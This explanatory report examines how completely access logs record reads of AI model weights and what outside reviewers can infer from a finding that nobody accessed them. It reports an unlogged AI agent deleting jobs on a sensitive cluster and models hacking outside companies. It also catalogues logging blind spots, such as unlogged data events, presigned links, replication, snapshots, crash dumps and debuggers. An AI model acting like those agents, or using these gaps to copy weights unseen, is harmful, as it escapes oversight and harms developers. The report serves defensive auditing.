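# Access Logs for AI Model Weights: How Complete They Are and What Outside Reviewers Can Conclude from Them

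## Model weights, access logs and the claim that nobody took them

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model performs well, and the final weights hold nearly everything the training run produced. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that a crashed run can resume, and again at the end. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot enforce its usage rules, apply its filters or monitor use.

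The research organisation RAND (2024) argued for guarding weights in particular, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Producing weights takes heavy spending on computing, data and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that spending and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

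### How large the weights are and where copies sit

Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Rounding each weight to one byte halves that but reduces the model's quality somewhat. A checkpoint meant for resuming training is several times larger because it also holds the running averages that the training procedure keeps for every weight.

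Two terabytes of model weights fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second link in under half an hour. RAND still counted size as an advantage for the defender, because copying that much data is easier to notice or block than copying a small secret. An engineer can memorize the model's architecture and take it out that way.

In ordinary use, the same weights exist in many places at once. A developer usually keeps its checkpoints in object storage, a cloud service for storing files. Research and training clusters copy them to shared disks so that many processors can load them quickly. The machines that answer users' questions often keep another copy on a local disk, and they always hold the weights, whole or in pieces, in working memory. Commercial partners add more places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the company's strongest Claude model at the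 time as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as well as its own service. Versions for US national security work run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic does not monitor usage. Each of these places may have its own log and administrator, and some may have no log at all.

### What one log entry holds

An access log automatically records who or what did something to a resource, when, and from where. The entry for a single file read typically gives the time, the account, the action, the file name, the caller's network address and whether the system allowed the request. Many logs also record the number of bytes sent. In an invented example, the account "eval-runner", at an internal address, successfully read part 17 of 400 of a checkpoint at 02:14:07 on 3 March, and the system sent five gigabytes.

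That entry does not identify the person who started the program, because "eval-runner" is a service account, an account that a program uses. It also does not show the purpose of the read or where the five gigabytes went next. One full load of this model produces 400 such entries, so if 500 serving machines each load it once a day, they add 200,000 legitimate entries daily. Someone using a stolen but valid credential would add entries of the same form.

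When a company says that nobody took its weights, it usually means that staff searched records like these for improper access and found none, which can be called an absence-of-access finding. How much a reviewer has to rely on that finding depends on the incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic reported no access to weights, which is easy to believe because such a key lets its holder query a model but normally gives no access to the stored files.

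An intruder inside a research cluster, or an employee with permission to read checkpoints, is a much harder case. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert anyone. In another episode from the same summary, an AI agent whose activity Anthropic was not logging deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. If the agent had copied a file instead, it would have caused no damage for staff to notice and left no record of the copying.

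### Who checks the claim

An outside reviewer is someone who checks a developer's claims but does not work for the developer. Some are auditors that companies hire to certify their controls. Anthropic holds a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation, for which an independent accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, and a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Such audits typically test samples. An auditor may confirm that staff review security alerts every week without assessing whether somebody read a particular checkpoint on a particular night.

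Specialist evaluators go deeper, though so far mostly on other questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and developers' safety claims, reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, which is separate from the appendix on weight security. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a four-week pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated there that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, which is useful to know about any reviewer's report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. That system monitors what AI agents do rather than who reads checkpoints, but a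 weight-access log would need a similar test.

The rest are public officials. Regulators can sometimes compel a company to hand over records, while individual legislators mostly have to ask. In an August 2026 letter, the office of US Representative Casar pressed Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies, and complained that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

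### Five conditions for an empty search result

An empty log search gives one of these reviewers evidence against improper access only if five conditions hold for the access in question.

1. The system records that kind of access. Reading a file through a storage service may leave an entry where reading the same numbers out of a machine's memory leaves none. The share of possible routes on which an access would leave a record is the log's coverage. Settings can shrink it without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, a setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-misuse filters for its human-feedback vendors also switched off the logging of what those filters would have flagged, across about 133 million exchanges. For eleven months an absence of flags from that traffic meant nothing. Anthropic later went back over transcripts it had kept and found no evidence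 of concerning misuse, which it could do only because it had a second record.

2. The record reached the log. Entries usually start on the machine where the event happened and travel over a network to a central store. A crashed collector, a full queue or a new cluster that nobody connected can lose them on the way.

3. Nobody altered or deleted the record afterwards. This property is the log's integrity, and it depends on who holds administrative rights over the store and on whether a change would leave a trace.

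4. The log still held the record when someone looked. In a later letter the Office of Rep. Casar noted that the earliest of the three hacking incidents dated from April 2026 and that Anthropic began its review on 23 July. A log with a 90-day retention period would by then have reached back only to 24 April. Together with working collection, adequate retention is what makes a log complete: every event that should be in it is there.

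5. The search that the reviewer saw would have found the record. A query can cover the wrong dates, the wrong buckets or only failed requests. It can also cover the wrong kind of evidence. Anthropic's review of the hacking incidents went through transcripts of its evaluations, and the letter faults its response on a question the lawmakers had asked about evidence outside the transcripts.

If any one of these conditions fails, the log can look just as empty as if nothing had happened, so doubts about each condition add to the doubt about the conclusion that nobody took the weights. Positive findings need less support, because a single entry showing that an unknown account read a checkpoint is evidence by itself, even if many other entries are missing.

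### What developers have published

Current practice owes much to RAND, which advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of systems with controlled and monitored access. This makes theft harder and also helps later log searches, because each copy outside those systems is another place where access may go unrecorded. RAND also observed that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted reading of the whole file, so developers can provide access through an interface that resists copying.

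The same work defined five security levels by the type of attacker a system could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attacks, and level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of the leading state-grade hacking organisations, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable among them.

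At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a model requires based on its capabilities. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies published by December 2025. Its comparison also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53.

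Anthropic has described its weight security in some detail, first in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's own tier of safeguards, and its numbering does not follow RAND's. The February 2026 risk report names ten notable controls:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth controls | Limit how fast data can leave sensitive environments |
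| Multi-party access | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only pre-approved software run on employee devices |
| Hardware security keys | Protect logins against fake login pages |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved, company-managed devices |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter |
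| Short privileged sessions | Force privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Separates environments of different sensitivity |
| Centralised security monitoring | Aggregates logs and searches them automatically for anomalies |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations |

Most of these controls exist to prevent or slow a theft, but some also leave useful evidence. Under the two-party rule Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. Investigators could compare those approvals with the list of reads. If Anthropic keeps the traffic figures from its egress controls, they could provide a record independent of the storage log.

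One of the ten lines is about logging itself, and it covers whether records reach a central place and whether anything searches them. In that line Anthropic does not give a retention period, name the systems that feed the central log or explain who can change it. The 2025 document adds automated alerts, network intrusion detection and honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has reason to touch. Some of the omissions are deliberate, since a precise account of the gaps would help an attacker. When Anthropic listed ten controls again in August 2026, it redacted caveats on six of them, and ai.rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six.

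The limits of ASL-3's scope matter more for anyone weighing a finding that nobody accessed the weights. Anthropic aims ASL-3 at most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and at unsophisticated insiders. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" and nation-state attackers with capabilities such as novel zero-day attack chains (sequences of attacks through flaws the software's makers do not yet know about). Anthropic counts as a sophisticated insider anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, whatever their skill. These people and their programs fill the log on an ordinary day, and their improper reads would look most like proper ones. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 is less demanding on this point.

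The August report excluded sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers from its scope, and Anthropic wrote in it that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of defending against them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a plan from the same document to "gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI development activities". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets 1 January 2027 as the target for moving towards this "eyes on everything" state, with AI systems searching the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. The plan covers much more than reads of weight files, which Anthropic may already log thoroughly. But in late 2026 the company was still building comprehensive central records of critical development work, so a search for improper access earlier that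 year can use only the older records.

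## What cloud storage logs record when a weight file is read

A few settings that the developer chooses determine whether cloud object storage records reads of a checkpoint, and the providers' default settings mostly leave reads out.

### One read, step by step

Suppose the "eval-runner" program from the earlier example runs on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The checkpoint is stored in S3, Amazon's object storage, in a bucket, a named container for files.

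The program first needs an identity, so it usually takes on a role, a set of permissions that several people or programs can share, and receives temporary credentials for it. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records that step. The program then signs a request with the credentials and sends it to S3.

S3 checks the signature and decides whether the role's permissions and the bucket's own rules allow the read. Whether a refused request is logged depends on why it was refused. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, CloudTrail includes requests that S3 refuses for lack of permission but omits requests with invalid credentials, which appear only in the separate S3 server access log. If the policy on a private network connection blocks the request, the bucket's owner gets no record in either log. No weights leave in any of these cases, but a burst of refusals can be the first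 sign that someone is trying out stolen credentials.

Loading programs often fetch a large file in pieces over several connections at once. AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* explains that CloudTrail logs each request as a separate event. A program that requests eight megabytes at a time therefore leaves 625 entries for one five-gigabyte file and 250,000 for the whole two-terabyte checkpoint, compared with 400 if it requested each file whole.

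CloudTrail then compares each event with the customer's trails, which define what events to keep and where to send them. It delivers only the events that match, so a trail that keeps only writes would omit all 250,000 reads. Delivery takes about five minutes on average, though AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* does not guarantee that time. If a faulty setting makes the destination unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying for 30 days.

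The delivered entries are not in chronological order. They are stored in folders by date, but according to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, an event close to midnight can land in the next day's folder. A reviewer who searches only the 3 March folder could therefore miss a read at 11:58 p.m. that day.

### Changing a bucket's permissions and reading the file inside

Cloud services separate the control plane, which handles settings and permissions, from the data plane, which handles the content. Creating a bucket or changing who may open it is a control-plane operation, while reading a checkpoint is a data-plane operation. CloudTrail records the first kind as management events and the second as data events.

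According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail by default records bucket-level calls, such as a change of bucket policy, but not requests for the files inside. An intruder who opens a bucket to outsiders therefore leaves a record, but one who steals the credentials of a program that can already read the bucket does not need to change any settings and may leave none.

cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail*, a post on a blog about Amazon's cloud, describes an investigation that ran into this limit. After someone leaked a set of AWS credentials, the blogger searched CloudTrail and could establish that nobody had used them to modify the infrastructure. Whether anybody had used them to download sensitive files from S3 was a question the log could not answer, because nobody had turned on data events. A company in that position can truthfully report that it searched its logs and found no improper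 access.

Logging of these reads is off by default because of volume and cost. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events, so recording one full load of the example checkpoint in eight-megabyte pieces costs 25 cents. If 500 machines each load it once a day, that comes to $125 a day, or about $46,000 a year before storage. This is little compared with the tens of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model, so cost is a poor reason to leave a checkpoint bucket unlogged. It is a better reason not to log everything, since training programs also read enormous numbers of data files.

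Companies can therefore log selectively, and AWS recommends logging data events for buckets that hold sensitive data. The procedure in AWS's *WKLD.07* has the customer clear the option that covers all current and future buckets and then add individual buckets by name. Data events for a bucket created later are not logged until somebody adds it. If an engineer copies a checkpoint into that bucket before then, the original bucket's log shows one read, and reads of the copy go unrecorded.

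### Default settings at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft divide their logs in the same way. Google's Admin Activity logs cover changes to settings, and its Data Access logs cover reads and writes of content. Microsoft Azure has an activity log for management operations and resource logs for operations within a service such as storage.

| Log | On by default? | What it records | Delivery |
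|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CloudTrail management events | Yes | Changes to settings and permissions | Best effort, usually within minutes |
| Amazon CloudTrail data events | No; costs extra | Reads, writes and deletions of files | Best effort, usually about five minutes |
| Amazon S3 server access logs | No | Requests to a bucket, with sizes and timings | Best effort, within a few hours; may be incomplete |
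| Google Admin Activity logs | Yes; customers cannot turn them off | Changes to settings and permissions | Always written |
| Google Data Access logs | No, except for the BigQuery database | Reads and writes of content; reads of settings | Written once enabled |
| Azure activity log | Yes | Management operations | Written automatically |
| Azure resource logs | No | Reads, writes and deletions of files | Sent once the customer chooses a destination |

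When Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a log as "always written", it means that customers cannot configure or disable the log. This does not guarantee that every entry is recorded. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that S3 server access logs rarely lose records but are "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Some requests may go unrecorded in the hour after a customer turns the logs on. The logs also lack the digital signatures that let customers check CloudTrail files for later changes.

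Occasional random loss of log records matters less for weights than these warnings suggest, because a thief who copies the whole example checkpoint makes at least 400 requests and perhaps 250,000. A log missing one record in a hundred would still hold nearly all of them. The danger is a failure that removes all the records at once, such as a bucket missing from the list of logged buckets, a trail that doesn't record reads, or a log destination that stays unreachable. A reviewer therefore learns more from the dated history of the logging settings than from the provider's general record of reliability.

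Google's Data Access logs can be enabled and still miss reads of weight files. Google splits these logs into reads of settings, reads of content and writes of content, and a customer can enable some without the others. Customers can also exempt named accounts from the log. An exempt account could read every checkpoint without leaving a Data Access entry, while the log for everybody else looked complete. A security check published by the vendor Cloudaware fails any configuration with such an exemption.

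Google's audit logs omit some accesses and record others without a name, whatever the customer enables. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* says the logs don't track access to public files, and a developer might make a file public by mistake. It also says that when a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console, the entry omits the user's email address and network address. Google suggests its separate storage usage logs for both cases.

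Since November 2025, AWS has also offered five-minute summaries of data events (AWS, 2025). A sample in *Aggregating data events* shows 800 write requests to one bucket in a five-minute window, without listing the individual requests or who made them. These summaries can reveal a sudden jump in traffic, but one improper read among 800 proper ones would not stand out. The customer can still check the detailed events.

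### A sample record, field by field

The invented record below shows "eval-runner" reading one whole part of the checkpoint. The field names follow the sample records that AWS publishes.

| Field | Example value | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | 3 March, 02:14:07 UTC | Whether a job was due to run then |
| eventName | GetObject | Why the caller wanted the file |
| userIdentity | Role "eval-runner", session "job-8841" | Which person started the session |
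| sourceIdentity | Absent | Who was behind the shared role |
| sourceIPAddress | 10.20.4.17 | Whether this is the caller's machine or a gateway |
| userAgent | Name of a common Python library | Whether the caller really used that software |
| requestParameters | Bucket "checkpoints", part 17 of 400 | Whether the caller was entitled to use this model for this purpose |
| additionalEventData | 5,000,000,000 bytes sent; signed in the usual way | Where the bytes went next |
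| errorCode | Absent, so the request succeeded | Nothing |

Two of these fields, the user agent and the network address, are less reliable than they look. AWS's *Identifying presigned requests* notes that the caller supplies the user-agent text, so a thief can imitate ordinary software. The network address is that of the last point where addresses were translated before the request reached S3, so a thousand machines that share one internet gateway can all appear under the gateway's address. For calls between its own services inside its production network, Google replaces the caller's address with the word "private".

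The hardest detail to reconstruct from the record is which person read the file. If an evaluation team shares a role, the log shows the same role name for every member. AWS lets administrators require a source identity, a label for the person or application behind a role session, which then appears in the record of each action. The user cannot change the label during the session, even by switching to a second role. However, AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* states that AWS does not control what the label contains. If users type their own labels, a dishonest user can enter a colleague's name. The label is much better evidence if the company's login system fills it in or a policy forces it to match the user's login name. CloudTrail does not capture the label when an AWS service acts on the person's behalf.

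When a researcher submits a job and a scheduling program starts it hours later, the storage log shows the scheduler's role. To identify the researcher, an investigator needs the scheduler's records, and both sets must share an identifier such as "job-8841". Google allows each storage request to carry up to four pieces of custom information, and its examples include a job name, a ticket number and a written justification. These make matching easier, but the requester supplies them, so someone who has stolen the scheduler's credentials can copy the job name from an earlier run.

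The scheduler's records are also the best way to check whether a read was part of a normal job. If no job with that number was running at 02:14, the entry is suspicious even if it looks ordinary. If the job was running, the entry is probably legitimate, though the person who submitted the job could have added a line of code to it that sends the file elsewhere.

The byte count can reveal unusually large downloads. AWS publishes a sample query that adds up the bytes each account has downloaded. If the "eval-runner" account normally downloads two terabytes a night and one night downloads four, an investigator has a reason to look further. But if a thief lets the normal job load the checkpoint and then copies it from the machine's disk, the storage log still shows the usual two terabytes.

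### Copies made inside the cloud

A thief can use the cloud service to copy the weights internally, at high speed, into an account the thief controls, without downloading them to a machine.

Marinov (2023), in *Security Advisory*, reported research by the security company Mitiga in which Google Cloud's logs recorded reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an outside bucket and viewing its metadata (details such as its creation time) as the same type of event. Google replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability but acknowledged that the logging could improve. Today Google Cloud writes two entries for a copy, one for the read and one for the write, and the read entry can name the bucket that received the data. The owner of the original file needs that detail because Google writes each Data Access entry to the project whose data the caller accessed, so the write entry may be in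 someone else's project.

Replication is harder to notice. A customer can set a rule that makes S3 copy every new file in a bucket to a second bucket, possibly in another account. Setting the rule is a control-plane operation and leaves a record by default. S3 then makes the copies itself, and they appear only among the data events, under the identity of an AWS service. Security teams have good reason to ignore such entries because there are so many of them. For example, the security company Elastic distributes an alert, *AWS S3 Credential File Retrieved from Bucket*, that is meant to detect the theft of password files and deliberately excludes reads by AWS services, including replication. A search for suspicious reads with the same filter would miss every replicated checkpoint. Checking the replication rules, and the record of who last changed them, is quicker and more reliable than looking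 for individual copies.

When a machine keeps a checkpoint from the bucket on a rented virtual disk, anyone with the right permission can take a snapshot, a copy of the whole disk at one moment. Taking a snapshot is a control-plane operation. Amazon also lets a caller read a snapshot's contents directly, block by block, without attaching it to a machine. AWS's *Logging data events* classes those reads as data events, so CloudTrail omits them unless the customer turns them on. Turning on data events for S3 does not cover them, because snapshots are a separate resource type with its own setting. A log of reads from the checkpoint bucket would show only the original, legitimate load.

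Someone with permission to read a file can also create a time-limited link to it, which Amazon calls a presigned URL. The link contains a signature and an expiry time, and anyone who has it can download the file until it expires. Creating the link leaves no log entry, because the signing happens on the creator's own machine without contacting S3. Downloads through the link do appear in both of Amazon's logs, if the customer has enabled them. The entry names the account that signed the link, so a stranger's download looks like a read by "eval-runner". It also shows the expiry setting and that the signature was in the web address, and a reviewer can search for that combination. If a developer's normal jobs never use such links, each one found needs an explanation.

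When one AWS account reads a file in another account's bucket, AWS delivers a record of the read to both accounts, provided that both have the right logging in place. If a commercial partner owns the bucket holding a developer's weights, the partner receives the owner's copy of the record, and the developer sees only what the partner agrees to share.

### Access by the cloud provider's own staff

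The logs discussed so far record ordinary requests to the storage service. The provider's employees maintain the machines underneath and might reach data by other means. Google offers customers a separate log, Access Transparency, which Google Cloud describes as recording its staff's actions when they access a customer's content. This log is useful for detecting access by a single curious or dishonest engineer, who would have to defeat colleagues' controls to stay out of it. It is weaker evidence against the company itself, because Google writes the log, and managers who ordered a theft could also order changes to it.

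An online dispute that began in November 2025 concerned that possibility. A critic of Anthropic pointed out that the company's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, while copies of its Claude models ran in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of those companies, with support from a senior executive, could reach a machine that held the weights, redirect a new copy to a different machine or alter the records of who had entered the building. Anthropic probably had no camera feeds or tamper-proof entry logs to reveal this. The critic concluded that the company was breaking its commitment, but thought an attempt unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year.

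Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that its ASL-3 protections cover all its cloud environments, and declined to discuss particular partners. According to the critic, he also pointed to the May 2025 change that took sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and did not specify whose employees they had to be. The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and argued that extending the term to partners' employees would put far more people out of scope than readers of the policy expected.

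A second Anthropic employee at first defended the wider meaning, saying that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. He later explained that he had meant authorised access to the weights themselves, so partner employees who could access only the machines were within scope. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. He could not explain why the policy referred to systems instead of weights.

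Another participant defended the cloud providers on technical grounds. AWS designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its rented machines, without any mechanism for its staff to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gap in that design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such hardware. The critic also took an Anthropic paper on the extra protections that data centres would need as a sign that current data centres lacked them.

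The critic has the stronger argument about wording, because a reader of the policy could not have told which partner employees it covered. The two sides are more evenly matched on the technical question. The Nitro design is good evidence that an ordinary AWS employee acting alone could not get access, but the critic's scenario involved a team with management's support and time alone with the hardware. The design also provides little evidence about Google's or Microsoft's machines.

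The meaning of a finding that nobody accessed the weights depends on whether partners' employees are in scope. If they are not, Anthropic can report no improper access without having looked for any by them. If they are, the search has to include records that only the partners hold, such as server room entries, staff logins to the underlying machines and logs like those from Access Transparency. The storage log cannot replace those records, because a technician who copies the memory of a running machine never sends a request to the bucket.

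## Routes to the weights that storage logs miss

The developer's own staff and programs can also reach the weights without sending a request to the bucket. Once a program has loaded a checkpoint, later reads happen on other machines and don't involve the storage service.

### What happens after one logged read

After "eval-runner" saves the example checkpoint to a local or shared disk, it copies the parts into main memory and then into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly NVIDIA GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of one NVIDIA B200 as 183 gigabytes, so the full model needs at least eleven B200s. If the job trains the model further, it writes new checkpoints, and serving machines load whichever one the developer releases.

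Once loaded, the weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026). Serving programs lay them out in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order. Someone who obtains only the raw memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and recover the model without the file.

Four kinds of record could cover these later reads:

- An operating-system audit trail records chosen events on one machine, such as a program opening a file or starting to inspect another program.
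- A job scheduler record shows who submitted a job, when it ran, on which machines and with what command.
- A remote-session recording captures what a person typed and saw after logging in to a machine.
- A debugger permission log shows who obtained the right to inspect running programs, and for how long.

Operating system audit logs do not record a program reading its own memory, because a program does that without asking the operating system. They can record every read of a file on disk, but the number of entries makes this difficult. If a machine loads the example checkpoint from its local disk one megabyte at a time, it adds two million entries to the log, and 500 machines loading it once a day add a billion. Logging only the opening of each file cuts that to 200,000 entries a day, which a company can easily keep, but those entries do not show how much of each file the program read.

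### Crash dumps and memory snapshots

When a program crashes, the system may save the contents of its memory to a file, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the fault. If the program was running a model, the dump can contain weights. On Linux machines that use the systemd dump handler, dumps are saved by default in a folder on the local disk and can be up to 32 gigabytes each, according to the manual page *coredump.conf(5)*. That limit is under two percent of the size of the example checkpoint. The handler also deletes old dumps to save space, so a dump may be gone by the time a reviewer asks what it contained.

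Accelerator dumps are much larger. They are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. Once an engineer turns them on, by default they save everything the program holds on the accelerator. For a large model, that is hundreds of gigabytes, according to *cuda debugging* (2025), a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. The file goes to the folder the program is running in, and the system does not print its location. Because many jobs run in temporary environments that disappear when the job fails, the guide suggests sending dumps to a permanent folder. This helps with debugging, but it leaves a lasting copy of the weights in a place that nobody lists as holding weights. The scheduler's record shows that the job failed and the system log may show the dump, but neither shows who later opened the file. A crash dump was also Microsoft's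 first explanation for how attackers obtained one of its signing keys.

A memory snapshot captures a whole running virtual machine, usually to move or restore it. If an administrator takes one through the cloud's control plane, the cloud's log should have an entry. If someone takes one on the physical host underneath, it doesn't appear in the virtual machine's audit trail, and the only record is whatever the host's owner keeps.

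### Debuggers, profilers and interactive sessions

A debugger lets an engineer pause a running program and read its memory, including any model weights loaded there. One setting that vLLM describes freezes the accelerator when an error occurs and waits for an engineer to attach a debugger, with all of the accelerator's memory still in place. Debugging is routine on a research cluster, and researchers usually debug their own jobs with rights they already have, so a permission log has no new grant to record. An audit trail could record each attachment, but the entry would look the same whether the engineer was looking for a fault or copying weights.

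Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, recommend treating these tools as a special category, giving developers only the access they need, using short-lived credentials, requiring a review before anyone uses features that reveal a model's internals, and logging each use.

Engineers also open command prompts on machines where jobs are running. These sessions normally have the job's permissions, so they can read the same weight files. Many companies send remote logins through a gateway that records them, but some schedulers also let users open a prompt inside their own running job, and the gateway may not record those sessions. Even a complete recording can mislead reviewers, because a script started in a two-minute session can run for hours after the recording ends.

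### Copies written by jobs, backups and retired disks

Rinberg and colleagues give two examples of copying from inside a developer's systems. In one, a malicious or compromised developer uses valid credentials to send whole checkpoints to outside storage. In the other, a training job on a shared cluster writes weights to a folder that every user can read, which requires only a careless setting. The scheduler records who submitted the job and perhaps the command, but not which files the job wrote. The storage log shows the new copy only if the job wrote it to a logged bucket.

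A search for reads of the original checkpoint would also miss reads of versions made from it, which are often more valuable than the original. A further-trained checkpoint has a different file name, and a version rounded to one byte per weight has a different name and is half the size. To find these reads, a developer needs an inventory that links each version to the versions made from it. RAND recommends a central inventory of models in production, which would help but would leave out most intermediate checkpoints.

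The same RAND table of weight controls recommends regular backups but has no entry for crash dumps, debuggers or logs of access. Backups protect the developer against losing a model, but each one is another copy to guard. Encryption helps, but as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only a small key, perhaps from a different and less protected server. For backups, records of restores and key use therefore matter as much as the storage log.

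When a developer retires a machine, any weights saved on its disk stay there until somebody wipes or destroys the disk. Reading that disk on another computer leaves no entry in any of the developer's logs. The usual evidence of disposal is an inventory entry and a destruction certificate, which record what the company or its contractor says happened to the disk. If the developer encrypted the disk from the start and destroyed the key, anyone who finds the disk can't read the weights, and the missing log matters much less.

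### A coverage table for an invented developer

Fernhill, an invented developer, trains models on its own research cluster and serves customers from rented cloud machines. It logs every read of its checkpoint bucket. Its serving machines run an audit trail that records when a program opens a weight file or attaches to another program. Fernhill turned this audit trail off on the research cluster because it slowed jobs. The scheduler records every research job, and a gateway records remote sessions but not the command prompts that users open inside their own jobs. Fernhill does not log debugger permissions. Its backups are in a second cloud account where nobody turned on data events.

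In the table, "Yes" means Fernhill has a record of the access itself. "Part" means the record covers only some accesses, or only related activity such as the job that was running. "GAP" means Fernhill could have such a record but does not, and a dash means this type of record cannot help.

| Route to the weights | Storage log | Audit trail | Scheduler | Session recording | Debugger log | Other record |
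|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the checkpoint bucket | Yes | – | Part | Part | – | – |
| Read from a local or shared disk | – | Part | Part | Part | – | – |
| Crash dump or memory snapshot | – | GAP | Part | – | – | System log: Part |
| Debugger or profiler | – | Part | Part | Part | GAP | – |
| Interactive session on a running job | – | Part | Part | Part | – | – |
| Copy or new checkpoint written by a job | Part | GAP | Part | – | – | – |
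| Restored backup | GAP | – | – | – | – | Key-use log: Part |
| Retired disk | – | – | – | – | – | Destruction certificate: Part |
| Memory read from outside the machine | – | – | – | – | – | Cloud provider's records: GAP |
| Weights hidden in model outputs | – | – | – | – | – | Output log: Part |

Fernhill logs every read of its checkpoint bucket, but this fully covers only one of the ten routes in the table. It could close four of the five gaps itself by auditing the dump folders and the research cluster, requiring permission for debuggers, and turning on data events for backups. Closing the fifth needs the cloud provider's agreement. The many partial records are useful mainly in combination. For example, a record of a file being opened on a serving machine at 3 a.m. is more useful if a session recording shows who was logged in. The table does not show how likely a thief is to use each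 route, so one "Yes" in ten rows does not mean that the logs cover ten percent of the risk.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing closes some of these routes instead of logging them. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and its administrators never hold. NVIDIA's recent accelerators extend this protection by encrypting the data they exchange with the processor and blocking outside access to their memory.

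The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed measurement of the software that the machine loaded at launch. A remote party can check it against the manufacturer's certificates. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to machines that pass this check. The log of released keys then lists the machines that could decrypt the weights. The hardware signs the attestation, so a developer's administrators cannot simply write a favourable one themselves. This makes it better evidence for an outside reviewer than most company records.

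The slowdown used to be a strong argument against using this protection. Jain and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 10 to 20 percent and conclude that most models run without it. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same eight-accelerator machine and found that well-configured systems lost only 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering users. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, and unsuitable software settings raised the slowdown to 30 or 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing security. Still, their results make the slowdown a weak reason to leave serving machines unprotected.

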